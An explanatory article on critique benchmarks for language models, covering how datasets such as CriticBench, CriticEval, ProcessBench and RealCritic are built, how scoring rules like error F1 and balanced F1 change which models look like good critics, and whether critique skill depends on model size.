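# How well language models of different sizes and families find errors: results from critique benchmarks

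## What critique benchmarks ask a model to do

Critique benchmarks test how well a language model finds errors. Each item pairs a problem with a proposed answer, usually written by another language model. The model being tested must judge whether the answer is wrong, locate the error, or correct it. Most problems come from mathematics, programming and question answering, where the right answer is already known.

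*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a benchmark built at Google. Razors come four to a pack and cost $4.00 a pack, the shop has a buy-one-get-one-free offer, and a customer called Heather has a $2.00 coupon. The task is to work out how many cents each razor costs if she buys two packs. PaLM-2-L, the large version of a 2023 Google language model, multiplied two packs by $4, took off $2 and divided the remaining $6 by eight razors to get 75 cents. The arithmetic is correct, but the solution ignores the offer. The researchers then prompted a model to assess this solution. It replied that the second pack is free, so Heather pays for only one and the eight razors cost her $2, or 25 cents each, and it ended with the one-word judgment "incorrect".

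Solving the razor problem means answering it from scratch, which papers usually call generation. A model's solving skill is its accuracy when it answers problems this way. A critique assesses a given answer and identifies its flaws, and the verdict is the judgment that the answer is correct or incorrect. A correction is a revised answer that a model produces after a critique. Papers differ on whether critique ability includes correction. Luo and colleagues count only finding flaws, whereas *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also includes correcting them.

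The critic is the model that judges an answer, and the author is the model that wrote it. In the razor example, PaLM-2-L both wrote and judged the answer, so this was self-critique. In cross-critique, the author is a different model.

Critics also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to predict text, so researchers usually test it by putting a few worked critiques in the prompt as a pattern for it to continue. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests, often based on people's ratings of its replies. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, has had further training to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. Any of these is a general model unless it has been trained specifically as a critic. A trained critic is a model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) to judge or critique answers.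 A process reward model, or PRM, is a trained critic that scores each step of a solution, usually without any written reasoning.

The results matter for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. A model that reliably finds flaws could help people check such work, but one that misses them would give false reassurance. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *ProcessBench*. They recruited experts with doctoral-level mathematics to mark errors in model-written solutions, but the experts became so hesitant on competition problems that the researchers had to give them reference solutions.

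### Four task formats

A verdict is the easiest part of a critique to score. The critic reads the problem and the answer, usually writes out an analysis, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect", which a program compares with a stored label. Luo and colleagues use this method, as do Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) in *CriticBench*, a benchmark from Tsinghua University. Neither group grades the analysis for the critique score. Luo and colleagues justify using the verdict as a proxy for the analysis by citing earlier work in which sound intermediate reasoning and right final answers went together. The proxy is loose, because a critic may reject a wrong answer only after misreading a line that was fine. And where half of the answers are wrong, a critic that guesses still gets about half of its verdicts right.

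Error localisation is harder to get right by guessing. Zheng and colleagues divide each solution into steps s₀, …, sₙ₋₁, and the critic outputs the index of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct.

One of their items asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model from Alibaba wrote the solution, which correctly begins by using the fact that cosine repeats every 360° to get cos 568° = cos 208°. Step 2 (the third step, since the count starts at zero) uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, because cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The solution therefore reaches cos 28°, but the right value of n is 152. The correct output for this item is 2, the number of the step with the error.

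Zheng and colleagues stop at the earliest error because the correctness of later steps is debatable. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the next lines may apply valid algebra to the false value, and it is hard to say whether those lines are right. They define errors fairly broadly, including miscalculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that undermine the solution.

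A critic can point to the right step and still misdescribe what is wrong with it. CriticEval, by Lan and colleagues, grades the text of the critique itself. OpenAI's GPT-4 compares each written critique with a reference critique revised by human annotators and gives it a mark from 1 to 10. This exposes vague or mistaken explanations that a verdict would hide, but the score then depends on GPT-4 as well as on the critic. CriticEval also sets a wider range of tasks than the other benchmarks. The critic gives feedback on a single answer, compares two answers, corrects an answer, and rates feedback written by another model, a task called meta-feedback. For feedback and comparison, the benchmark scores both the written critique and a plain judgment, which is a quality score for feedback and a preference for comparison. For meta-feedback, it scores only the rating.

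The remaining format judges a critique by the solution that follows it. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the critic write a critique and then a new solution, and counts only whether the new solution reaches the right answer. In the razor case, the critic would have to answer 25 cents and would get no credit for only noticing that 75 is wrong. Lin and colleagues and Lan and colleagues also test correction, but they score it separately from the critique.

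When a benchmark asks for a critique followed by a correction, a model can ignore the given answer, solve the problem from scratch and get the point without criticising anything, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. They adjusted the prompt and added a check on the outputs to limit this. A model that identifies exactly what is wrong but cannot solve the problem will still fail, so the format measures critique and solving skill together. RealCritic also lets researchers test a model on its own fresh solutions, and over several rounds in which the model revises its earlier critique and correction.

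### The name CriticBench

Three research groups have used the name CriticBench for different datasets. Luo and colleagues used it first, in 2023, and Lin and colleagues used it in February 2024. Lan and colleagues also used it in the first version of their paper, posted on 21 February 2024, but had renamed their benchmark *CriticEval* by the time the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. From here on, Google CriticBench means the dataset of Luo and colleagues, and Tsinghua CriticBench means the dataset of Lin and colleagues.

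The two benchmarks share some source problems and the verdict format, but they differ in who wrote the answers, how the answers were labeled and how scores are calculated. A model's score on one is therefore weak evidence of its score on the other. Tang and colleagues list the Google dataset as unreleased, so a CriticBench score reported by an outside group most likely comes from the Tsinghua benchmark.

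### How researchers built the five benchmarks

| Benchmark | Tasks | Size | Authors of the answers | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google CriticBench, by Luo and colleagues | School mathematics, Python coding, factual questions | 3,234 answers | PaLM-2 base models | Answer keys and unit tests |
| Tsinghua CriticBench, by Lin and colleagues | 15 datasets in mathematics, commonsense, symbolic reasoning, coding and algorithmic tasks | About 3,800 answers | Eight LLaMA-2, Vicuna and GPT models | Matching rules and GPT-4, with manual review where they disagree |
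| CriticEval, by Lan and colleagues | Nine, including translation, summaries, chat, mathematics and coding | 3,608 items for written critiques | Open and closed models of varied ability | Human ratings, and GPT-4 critiques that people revised |
| ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues | Mathematics from grade school to Olympiad level | 3,400 solutions | 12 Qwen and LLaMA models | Three agreeing experts, out of at most five |
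| RealCritic, by Tang and colleagues | Five mathematics sets, three multiple-choice sets | 2,093 solutions | Mostly open models: Qwen2.5, LLaMA-3.1, DeepSeek | Known final answers |

All five groups took their problems from existing public datasets. At least four of the benchmarks use GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that includes the razor problem. Google CriticBench also uses HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python exercises, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on popular misconceptions. Tsinghua CriticBench covers a wider range of tasks, including counting the objects in a list and repeating words according to an instruction. Zheng and colleagues used only mathematics problems. They took most of them from competitions and Olympiads because the older sets had become less challenging for the models of the time.

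The benchmarks differ more in how they choose wrong answers. An obviously silly answer tests very little, and Luo and colleagues took some trouble to avoid them. They used five sizes of PaLM-2 and a coding variant to sample 64 answers to each mathematics and factual question and 100 to each coding exercise. After removing empty and invalid answers, they had 780,000. From these they drew one right and one wrong answer to each question from each model, about 15,000 in all.

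For the wrong solution, they looked for what the literature calls a convincing wrong answer. If 50 of 100 sampled solutions end in the right number, 40 in one wrong number and 10 in another, the wrong solution comes from the 40. For code, they chose programs that passed most of the unit tests (short automatic checks on what a program returns) but failed at least one. In the two non-coding sets they also favoured longer solutions, and they discarded everything written by the two smallest models as too poor.

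A last filter removed questions that were too easy or too hard. Luo and colleagues define a question's correctness rate as

correctness rate = (number of sampled answers that are right) / (number that give the most common wrong answer).

In the 50–40–10 case the rate is 50/40, or 1.25. A rate near 1 means that the model gives the right answer about as often as one particular wrong answer. The benchmark includes mathematics items with rates from about 0.35 to 1.41, such as the razor problem, at 0.93. Coding answers could not be counted in the same way, so the coding filter used the ratio of right to wrong programs and removed only the easier exercises. The final set has 1,617 right answers and 1,617 wrong ones. It is hard by design, particularly for PaLM-2, because that model's answers were used to filter the items. A low score therefore need not mean that a critic would miss everyday mistakes.

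Tang and colleagues also favoured difficult items but selected them differently. They removed questions that every solution-writing model got right. When several models got a question wrong, they kept the wrong solution from the strongest of them, expecting it to contain more detailed reasoning for the critic to examine. When several got it right, they kept the solution from the weakest of them. Such a solution often reaches the right answer through muddled or even mistaken steps, which can lead the critic to change the answer to a wrong one. Of the 2,093 solutions, 1,049 are wrong.

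Lin and colleagues sampled answers at random, without any such steering. Each of their eight author models answered every question once, and the researchers removed responses without valid reasoning before sampling. About 52% of the resulting answers are wrong. They then gave the same answers to 17 critics, including two trained critics, Auto-J and UltraCM. Lan and colleagues instead sorted answers by quality. Human raters, assisted by a version of GPT-4, scored the answers, and the researchers chose low-, medium- and high-quality ones for each task, along with some fully correct ones, to show how critics perform as flaws become harder to spot.

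The other large difference between benchmarks is how they label solutions as right or wrong. The simplest method is to check the final answer against an answer key, but a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a critic that objects to the bad step is then marked wrong. Lin and colleagues tried to catch such cases by having GPT-4 re-examine the labels that their matching rules had produced, and they settled disagreements by hand. They also found questions about dates for which none of the listed options was correct.

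Zheng and colleagues had experts read every solution step by step, including those with right final answers. Among the right-answer solutions, the experts found errors in 3.5% of those to GSM8K's grade-school problems and 18.8% of those to MATH's competition problems. On OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which both hold Olympiad-level problems, the shares were 32.2% and 51.8%. A right final answer is thus decent evidence that a solution is sound on grade-school problems, but poor evidence on Olympiad-level ones. These hidden errors also explain why 2,221 of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, or 65%, contain an error, even though the researchers chose equal numbers with right and wrong final answers.

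Expert labels are expensive, and experts often disagree. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues started with three annotators per solution. If those three disagreed, they added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same result. They discarded the solutions that never reached this agreement, about 30% of the total. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on the location of the error in only 47.8% of cases, compared with 66.7% for GSM8K. ProcessBench therefore tests critics only on errors that experts can agree about when they have a reference solution. It leaves out the disputed errors, which may well include some of the hardest.

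The reference critique is the label in CriticEval that takes the most work to produce. GPT-4 wrote the first draft, with the right answers supplied for mathematics and coding, and human annotators then reviewed and revised it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the draft inevitably influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks such as general chat. GPT-4 also helps mark the critiques that the tested models write.

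## How scoring rules change which models look like good critics

A critic can fail by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. Scoring rules weight these two failures differently, so a model that rarely objects can score fairly well under one rule and very poorly under another.

### Accuracy and error F1

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right:

accuracy = (wrong answers rejected + right answers accepted) / (all answers).

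Luo and colleagues score critics on Google CriticBench by accuracy, the share of answers a critic correctly labels as right or wrong. Half of the benchmark's answers are wrong, so a critic that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy works less well on unbalanced data. If only 10 of 100 answers are wrong, a critic that accepts all of them scores 90% without finding a single error.

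Partly to avoid this problem, Lin and colleagues score the Tsinghua CriticBench by error F1. Precision is the share of the critic's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of the wrong answers that it rejects. Error F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

error F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 50 of 100 answers are wrong and a critic rejects 40 answers, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 75% (30/40) and its recall is 60% (30/50). Its error F1 is therefore 66.7 (papers usually multiply F1 scores by 100), while its accuracy is 70%.

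In the Tsinghua benchmark, 51.63% of the answers are wrong. A coin-flipping critic has a precision of 51.63% and a recall of 50%, which gives an error F1 of 50.8. Lin and colleagues print this figure as their baseline for random guessing. They do not give the score of a critic that calls every answer wrong, but it follows from the same formula. Precision is still 51.63%, recall is 100%, and error F1 comes to about 68.1. (This assumes that they computed the score over all answers pooled together, as the match with 50.8 suggests.)

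Few of the published scores beat 68.1, the score a model would get by rejecting everything unread. GPT-4 does so under all three prompts, with scores from 78.75 to 86.04. GPT-3.5 scores 69.94 under one prompt but 51.44 and 59.88 under the others. No other model reaches 68.1, including the two trained critics. The chat version of LLaMA-2-70B comes closest at 67.64, which is slightly worse than rejecting everything, although Lin and colleagues list it as almost 17 points better than random guessing.

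The score a model would get by rejecting every answer also varies by subject. About 66% of the mathematics answers are wrong, compared with 34% of the answers to the algorithmic tasks, so rejecting everything scores about 79.9 in mathematics and 50.8 in algorithmic tasks. Mixtral-8×7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has the second-best mathematics score when the prompt includes worked examples, but its 72.43 is about 7.5 points lower than rejecting every answer would score.

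A useful critic can still score below 68.1. A critic that rejects half of the wrong answers and only 5% of the right ones would have an error F1 of 64.6 on the Tsinghua mix. About 91% of its objections would be justified, and most people would prefer it to a critic that objects to everything.

### Balanced F1 and balanced accuracy

Zheng and colleagues score ProcessBench by a different harmonic mean. They calculate the critic's accuracy on flawed solutions, a, and its accuracy on flawless ones, b, and combine them:

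balanced F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b).

The harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), combines a critic's accuracy on flawed solutions (a) with its accuracy on flawless ones (b). It is meant to balance two faults, being too critical and being unable to find errors. A critic that always answers "no error" has a = 0 and b = 100, so it scores 0. A critic with 5% accuracy on flawed solutions and 95% on flawless ones scores 2 × 5 × 95 / 100 = 9.5, although the ordinary average of the two is 50.

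Some real models come close to these extremes. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model from Alibaba, accepted every flawless solution but located the error in only 7.7% of the flawed ones. Its plain accuracy would be about 52%, but its balanced F1 is 14.3. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B located the error in 44.4% of flawed solutions but accepted only 6.2% of flawless ones, for a balanced F1 of 10.9. The two F1 scores are similar even though the Qwen model hardly ever reports an error and the Llama model nearly always does. The separate accuracies, which Zheng and colleagues also publish, are therefore worth checking.

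The table below applies the three rules to four imaginary critics on the Tsinghua mix of answers. Balanced F1 here uses only the critics' verdicts and does not require them to name the faulty step.

| Critic | Accuracy | Error F1 | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50.0 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Rejects everything | 51.6 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 48.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones | 71.8 | 64.6 | 65.5 |

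Only error F1 gives the top rank to a critic that rejects every solution. On ProcessBench itself, guessing scores far below 50, because a critic gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the right step. If every solution has five steps, a critic that flips a coin to decide whether there is an error and then picks a step at random will get 10% of the flawed solutions and 50% of the flawless ones right, for a balanced F1 of about 17. A score of 50 is therefore respectable on ProcessBench, even though it is no better than chance on the Tsinghua benchmark.

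Balanced F1 is still in use. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) adopts the metric because it penalises critics that do well on one kind of answer and fail on the other. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports it for ProcessBench.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), a group mostly from Meta, instead recommend an ordinary average, (a + b)/2, called balanced accuracy. They argue for it when a model acts as a judge to compare how often other models misbehave. Suppose a judge flags a share t of the bad responses and a share f of the good ones. If a model's true rate of bad responses is x, the measured rate will be t·x + f·(1 − x). The difference between two models' measured rates is therefore (t − f) times the difference between their true rates. Balanced accuracy increases with t − f, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy shrinks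 real differences the least.

In one case from Collot and colleagues, two judges assess 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%. If two models' true violation rates were 10 points apart, A would show a gap of about 6 points and B about 5. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three random judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of them, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

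This argument applies to comparing models, but a critic may be used for something else. If a person has to check every objection, judge B may well be the better choice, because 41% of its objections were correct, compared with 32% of judge A's.

An ordinary average suits error localisation badly, because a model that always answered "no error" would still score 50. The choice of average also affects how models rank. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, got 61.4% of flawed and 54.6% of flawless solutions right. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from the same company, got 38.7% and 92.6%. QwQ leads on balanced F1, 57.8 to 54.6, but an ordinary average would put Qwen2.5 ahead by about 66 to 58. QwQ finds many more of the errors but also raises many more false alarms, and the two scoring methods weight these differently.

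### Prompts, votes and cut-offs

How often a model flags errors also depends on how researchers word the prompt. Lin and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, with two prompts that had no worked examples. When asked only for a verdict, the model flagged 22.04% of the answers as wrong. When also asked for an analysis, it flagged 4.8%. In fact, 51.63% of the answers were wrong. Error F1 was 40.99 with the first prompt and 11.84 with the second.

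From these figures, the model's precision works out to just under 70% under both prompts, while its recall fell from about 29% to about 6%. Its objections stayed about as reliable, but it made far fewer of them. Both scores are below the coin-flipping baseline, but the objections were still somewhat informative, since about 70% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 52% of all answers. Lin and colleagues suspect that the model had too little training on critique tasks to cope without examples.

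Asking for an analysis can also raise a model's score, as it did for the larger Vicuna-33B, which went from 23.96 to 45.64. The prompt can even change which model scores higher. The chat version of LLaMA-2-7B beat the instruction-tuned Mixtral-8×7B 60.47 to 33.36 with the verdict-only prompt, but Mixtral won 53.67 to 42.31 when the prompt included worked examples. Lin and colleagues base most of their later analysis on the prompt with examples, which seems the fairer comparison, though it is still only one of many possible prompts.

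The format also affects newer judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judges that give the verdict before the critique with judges that give it afterwards. Giving the verdict first produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, but it did so by making the judges more likely to give positive verdicts, so they recognised more of the positive cases and fewer of the negative ones.

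The number of attempts a model gets matters just as much for some critics. Zheng and colleagues ran each open model eight times on every solution and took a majority vote. They also report results from greedy decoding, in which the model answers once and always picks the most likely next piece of text. Averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench, QwQ-32B-Preview scores 71.5 with voting and 49.1 with greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct drops only from 61.2 to 58.5, so it trails QwQ by 10 points with voting but leads by 9 with greedy decoding. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.9 with greedy decoding alone, so QwQ's published lead over it is based on eight attempts against one.

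For some process reward models, researchers must also decide how low a step's score has to be to count as an error. For two such models from Skywork, Zheng and colleagues picked the cut-off that gave the best balanced F1 on GSM8K and kept it for the harder problems. A separate cut-off for OlympiadBench would have raised the larger model's score there from 22.9 to 27.1, but the model would still have been a weak critic on Olympiad problems.

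### Right verdicts with bad critiques

All of these formulas score the verdict or the step number without checking whether the critique behind it is sound. Tang and colleagues checked how often a correct verdict comes with a sound critique. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique solutions to 100 competition problems from the Tsinghua benchmark, and graduate students in science and engineering then read the critiques.

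| Share of all critiques | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |
| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% |

The model's verdict was correct in 81.3% of cases, but almost a third of those correct verdicts (26.0% of all cases) came with low-quality critiques. A critique counted as low-quality if it missed the true error in a wrong solution, or if it claimed to find an error in a step of a correct solution but accepted the solution anyway.

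In the column for wrong verdicts, the students marked a critique as low-quality only if it contradicted its own verdict. A critique that called every step of a wrong solution correct and accepted it would therefore count as high-quality. The 14.6% figure shows how many critiques were consistent with their verdicts, not whether they were useful. The check also covers only one critic and one kind of problem, so the size of the gap may differ for others.

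Models probably differ in how often they reach a correct verdict by checking the answer themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines judges that read an exchange between a model proposing an answer and a model criticising it. Two Qwen3.5 judges worked out or evaluated the answer themselves in essentially every case where their verdict was right. gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, often took a shortcut when it had opening statements from both sides, such as deferring to a view they shared, even in cases where its verdict was right.

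### Scoring the correction

In RealCritic, Tang and colleagues score only the corrected answer, so a critic that notices an error but misunderstands it usually loses the credit it would have earned for a bare verdict. A model can still earn points under this rule without judging the given solution. About half of the given solutions are right, so a model that approves everything and repeats the given answers scores about 50%. A model that ignores the given solution and solves the problem from scratch scores its usual accuracy on those problems. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model specialised in mathematics, would have done better this way, since it answered 67.6% of the problems correctly on its own but only 58.7% when it critiqued and corrected other models' solutions. Four of the six models tested did better on their own, though for LLaMA-3.1-70B the difference was just 0.2 points.

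Tang and colleagues wrote a strict prompt to discourage critics from solving the problem from scratch. The critic must go through the solution step by step, stop at the first error, explain it and give the step's number. The correction must then copy the steps before the error and continue from there. The researchers also used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to look for outputs that solved the problem before critiquing the solution, or that sidestepped the error they had pointed out. When experts reviewed 100 outputs by hand, 98% followed the required format, and the team decided not to make the automatic check compulsory in the benchmark.

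The safeguards are sensible, but they apply only to the written critique. A model can still solve the problem first and then write a critique that leads to its answer, which is particularly hard to rule out for a reasoning model such as o1-mini, whose chain of thought is hidden from the user. The low scores of Qwen2.5-Math-72B suggest that at least some models were not simply solving the problems from scratch, since they would have scored higher if they had.

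Tang and colleagues also tested three models on a separate set of only wrong solutions, where approving everything earns 0. Unlike the mixed set, this set gives no credit for leaving right answers alone. The order of the models reversed between the two sets. On the mixed set, Qwen2.5-Math-72B led with 58.7%, followed by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with 57.2% and LLaMA-3.1-70B with 55.8%. On the wrong solutions, LLaMA-3.1-70B led with 41.5%, followed by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with 39.7% and Qwen2.5-Math-72B with 37.5%. The gaps are only a few points, so neither order deserves much weight.

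Another way to score the content of a critique is to require evidence for it. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a critic must make a specific claim and supply something that a verifier can check, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a violated constraint. The critique counts only if the verifier upholds the claim within a fixed amount of effort. A critic may also claim that the question itself is faulty, or that the answer leaves out too much to be checked. A critic gets no credit for solving the problem from scratch unless doing so leads to an objection the verifier can check, but the score depends on how good the verifier is.

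### Labels taken from final answers

Any of these rules can give a critic the wrong score if the labels are wrong. Labels based on final answers miss errors in solutions that reach the right answer. In ProcessBench, the share of right-answer solutions with such errors ranges from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues found that this share rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was notably worse than the rest.

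Labels based only on final answers penalise the most careful critics on Olympiad problems. The Omni-MATH part has 500 solutions with wrong final answers and 500 with right ones, but 259 of the latter contain an error. A perfect critic would therefore reject 759 solutions. With final-answer labels, 259 of those rejections would be marked wrong, and its accuracy would be 74.1%. On GSM8K, only 7 of its 400 verdicts would be marked wrong, and its accuracy would be about 98%. A model that ignored the reasoning and compared each final answer with its own correct one would get 100% on both.

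Unit tests can miss errors in the same way. Lin and colleagues describe a program that should keep only the words in a sentence whose length is a prime number. The program checks only for lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 7. It passes every test, but it would drop "mathematics", which has 11 letters, also a prime number. GPT-4 called the program wrong, and the researchers changed the program's label after reviewing it by hand. Labels can also mark correct answers as wrong. The researchers' matching rules had rejected "Polk County" because the answer key had only "polk".

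RealCritic also relies on known final answers, but its scoring makes hidden errors less harmful. A critic that reaches the right answer gets the point whether it objects to a bad step or overlooks it, so its scores don't show which critics noticed the error.

Developers face the same problem when they train process reward models. One way to label a step without human annotators is to have a model continue from it many times and count how often it reaches the right final answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team compared models trained on such estimates with one trained on human labels for each step. The models trained on estimates were significantly worse at locating errors on ProcessBench, even though they had more training data. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that the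 estimates are noisy and depend heavily on which model writes the continuations. A wrong step can look sound because a strong model corrects the mistake and still reaches the right answer.

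## Whether critique skill appears only in large models

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually put the size in the model's name, so Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters. Researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. If critique skill is emergent, a small general model will be useless as a critic, and anyone who needs a critic must pay for a large model or train a small one specially. Luo and colleagues gave this as a reason to find out whether critique skill is emergent before building anything that relies on model-written critiques.

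### The early case for emergence

The conjecture that critique skill appears only in large models comes from a blog post, *Can LLMs Critique and Iterate on Their Own Outputs?* (Jang, 2023). Jang asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude for a poem that does not rhyme, and all three wrote poems that rhymed. When he asked whether the poem met the assignment, GPT-4 answered that it did not and wrote a better one, though a few rhymes remained. GPT-3.5 and Claude both answered incorrectly that their poems did not rhyme.

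Jang found the same split on an altered river-crossing puzzle, in which nobody may leave the lion alone with either the goat or the cabbage. GPT-4 recognised that its solution broke the rules, but its second attempt began with the same bad move. The other chatbots insisted that they had solved the puzzle. GPT-4 also retracted a wrong product of two five-digit numbers and then gave another wrong one. As a check, Jang asked it about its correct products of small numbers, and it kept those answers, so the question alone did not always make it retract an answer.

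Jang suggested that critique skill emerges at some scale of model size and data quality, or that OpenAI had an undisclosed training trick. He called his evidence "just a few anecdotal examples". They are also weak evidence about size in particular, because the models came from different companies, were trained differently and had no published parameter counts.

Luo and colleagues tested Jang's hypothesis on Google CriticBench. They ran PaLM-2, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models of several sizes, and included ChatGPT only for reference because its size was undisclosed and it was instruction-tuned. On grade-school mathematics and factual questions, every model of medium size or smaller scored about as well as guessing, and only PaLM-2-L was clearly better. No model did well on the coding items. Luo and colleagues concluded that their results support the hypothesis and that critique ability is a mark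 of a strong model.

The result is real, but the conclusion goes beyond it. Apart from ChatGPT, the models tested were all base models, so the results provide little evidence about instruction-tuned ones. The researchers also kept mainly questions on which PaLM-2 was uncertain. In a separate test without that filter, PaLM-2 critics were more accurate on questions the model was more certain about. The filter therefore removed many of the questions on which a weaker critic had the best chance of being right.

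Each of the three tasks has only about 1,000 items, so the margin of error around a score of 50% is about three points either way. A critic with a true accuracy of 52% would be hard to tell from one that guesses. "Near chance" on this benchmark means that any skill is too weak to be useful there, not that the skill is absent. The results also cannot give a threshold in parameters for PaLM-2, because its sizes are labeled by letter.

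### A threshold at 13 billion parameters

Lin and colleagues report that on the Tsinghua CriticBench, models with more than 13 billion parameters show some critique ability, which they define as an error F1 above the 50.8 of random guessing. The claim roughly fits the scores they obtained with worked examples in the prompt. Vicuna-33B scored 51.83 and the base version of LLaMA-2-70B scored 52.48, while the LLaMA-2 and Vicuna models with 7 or 13 billion parameters all scored below 50.8.

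There are exceptions even in that column. Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.70, which beats both Vicuna-33B and LLaMA-2-70B. Among the LLaMA-2 base models, the one with 13 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 7 billion. And the other two prompts, which give no examples, produce quite different patterns:

| Series and prompt | 7B | 13B | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 base, worked examples | 41.3 | 32.5 | 52.5 (70B) |
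| LLaMA-2 chat, worked examples | 42.3 | 47.8 | 59.9 (70B) |
| LLaMA-2 chat, verdict only | 60.5 | 58.4 | 67.6 (70B) |
| LLaMA-2 chat, analysis and verdict | 46.8 | 42.9 | 53.2 (70B) |
| Vicuna, worked examples | 40.6 | 46.1 | 51.8 (33B) |
| Vicuna, verdict only | 6.5 | 41.0 | 24.0 (33B) |
| Vicuna, analysis and verdict | 11.8 | 11.8 | 45.6 (33B) |

With the verdict-only prompt, all three LLaMA-2 chat models scored above 50.8, including the smallest, and none of the Vicuna models did. If changing the prompt and model family moves the threshold from below 7 billion parameters to above 33 billion, size alone does not determine whether a model has critique skill.

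The margins are also thin for Vicuna-33B, which beat the baseline by 1.0 points, and LLaMA-2-70B, which beat it by 1.7. GPT-4 beat it by 35. The baseline is weak, since a critic that rejected every answer without reading it would score about 68. The lower score at 13 billion parameters in the LLaMA-2 base series may reflect a change in how often the model objects more than a loss of skill. The Tsinghua data support only a loose tendency for larger models to score higher, with the largest model scoring best in six of the seven rows.

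### Size series on ProcessBench

ProcessBench is better suited to this question because it covers six model families at two or more sizes each and reports accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions separately. The table shows averages over the benchmark's four parts. The first column of scores and the last two columns all use a majority vote over eight attempts.

| Model | Balanced F1, eight votes | Balanced F1, one attempt | Flawed solutions: error located | Flawless solutions accepted |
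|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1 | 7.7 | 31% | 7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 29.1 | 36.7 | 18% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 14.1 | 38% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.7 | 44.2 | 41% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 13.6 | 4.5 | 28% | 10% |
| Qwen2-72B | 49.8 | 47.5 | 40% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.6 | 36.8 | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.2 | 50.5 | 38% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.3 | 45.2 | 34% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 58.5 | 46% | 93% |
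| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6.7 | 0.1 | 4% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 37.8 | 22.0 | 24% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.1 | 53.3 | 41% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.9 | 17.3 | 11% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 45.5 | 43.1 | 31% | 96% |

In every family, the largest model scores far above the smallest, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that models within a family get better at identifying errors as they get larger. Llama-3.1 scores 5.1 at 8 billion parameters and 52.7 at 70 billion, which looks as if the smaller model lacks the skill and the larger one has it.

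The last two columns, however, suggest that the two Llama-3.1 models differ mainly in how often they accept flawless solutions. The 8B model accepted 3% of them and the 70B model 74%. The 8B model located the error in 38% of flawed solutions, nearly as many as the 70B model's 41%, and did better on the MATH part, by 41.9% to 35.4%. Llama-3 is a more extreme case, since its larger model located fewer errors than the smaller one and still scored more than twice as high.

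Llama-3.1-8B objects to nearly everything, so it will sometimes pick the right step by luck, but luck does not seem to account for its 38% success rate. Flawed GSM8K solutions have 5.3 steps on average, so random picking would be right about a fifth of the time, while the model was right 44.4% of the time. On OlympiadBench, with 8.9 steps, random picking would be right about 11% of the time, and the model reached 32.4%. Some of the gap may arise because errors cluster in the early steps, so a critic that always pointed near the start would beat random picking. Still, the small Llama models often seem to have been able to tell which step was the worst, though not when a solution had no errors.

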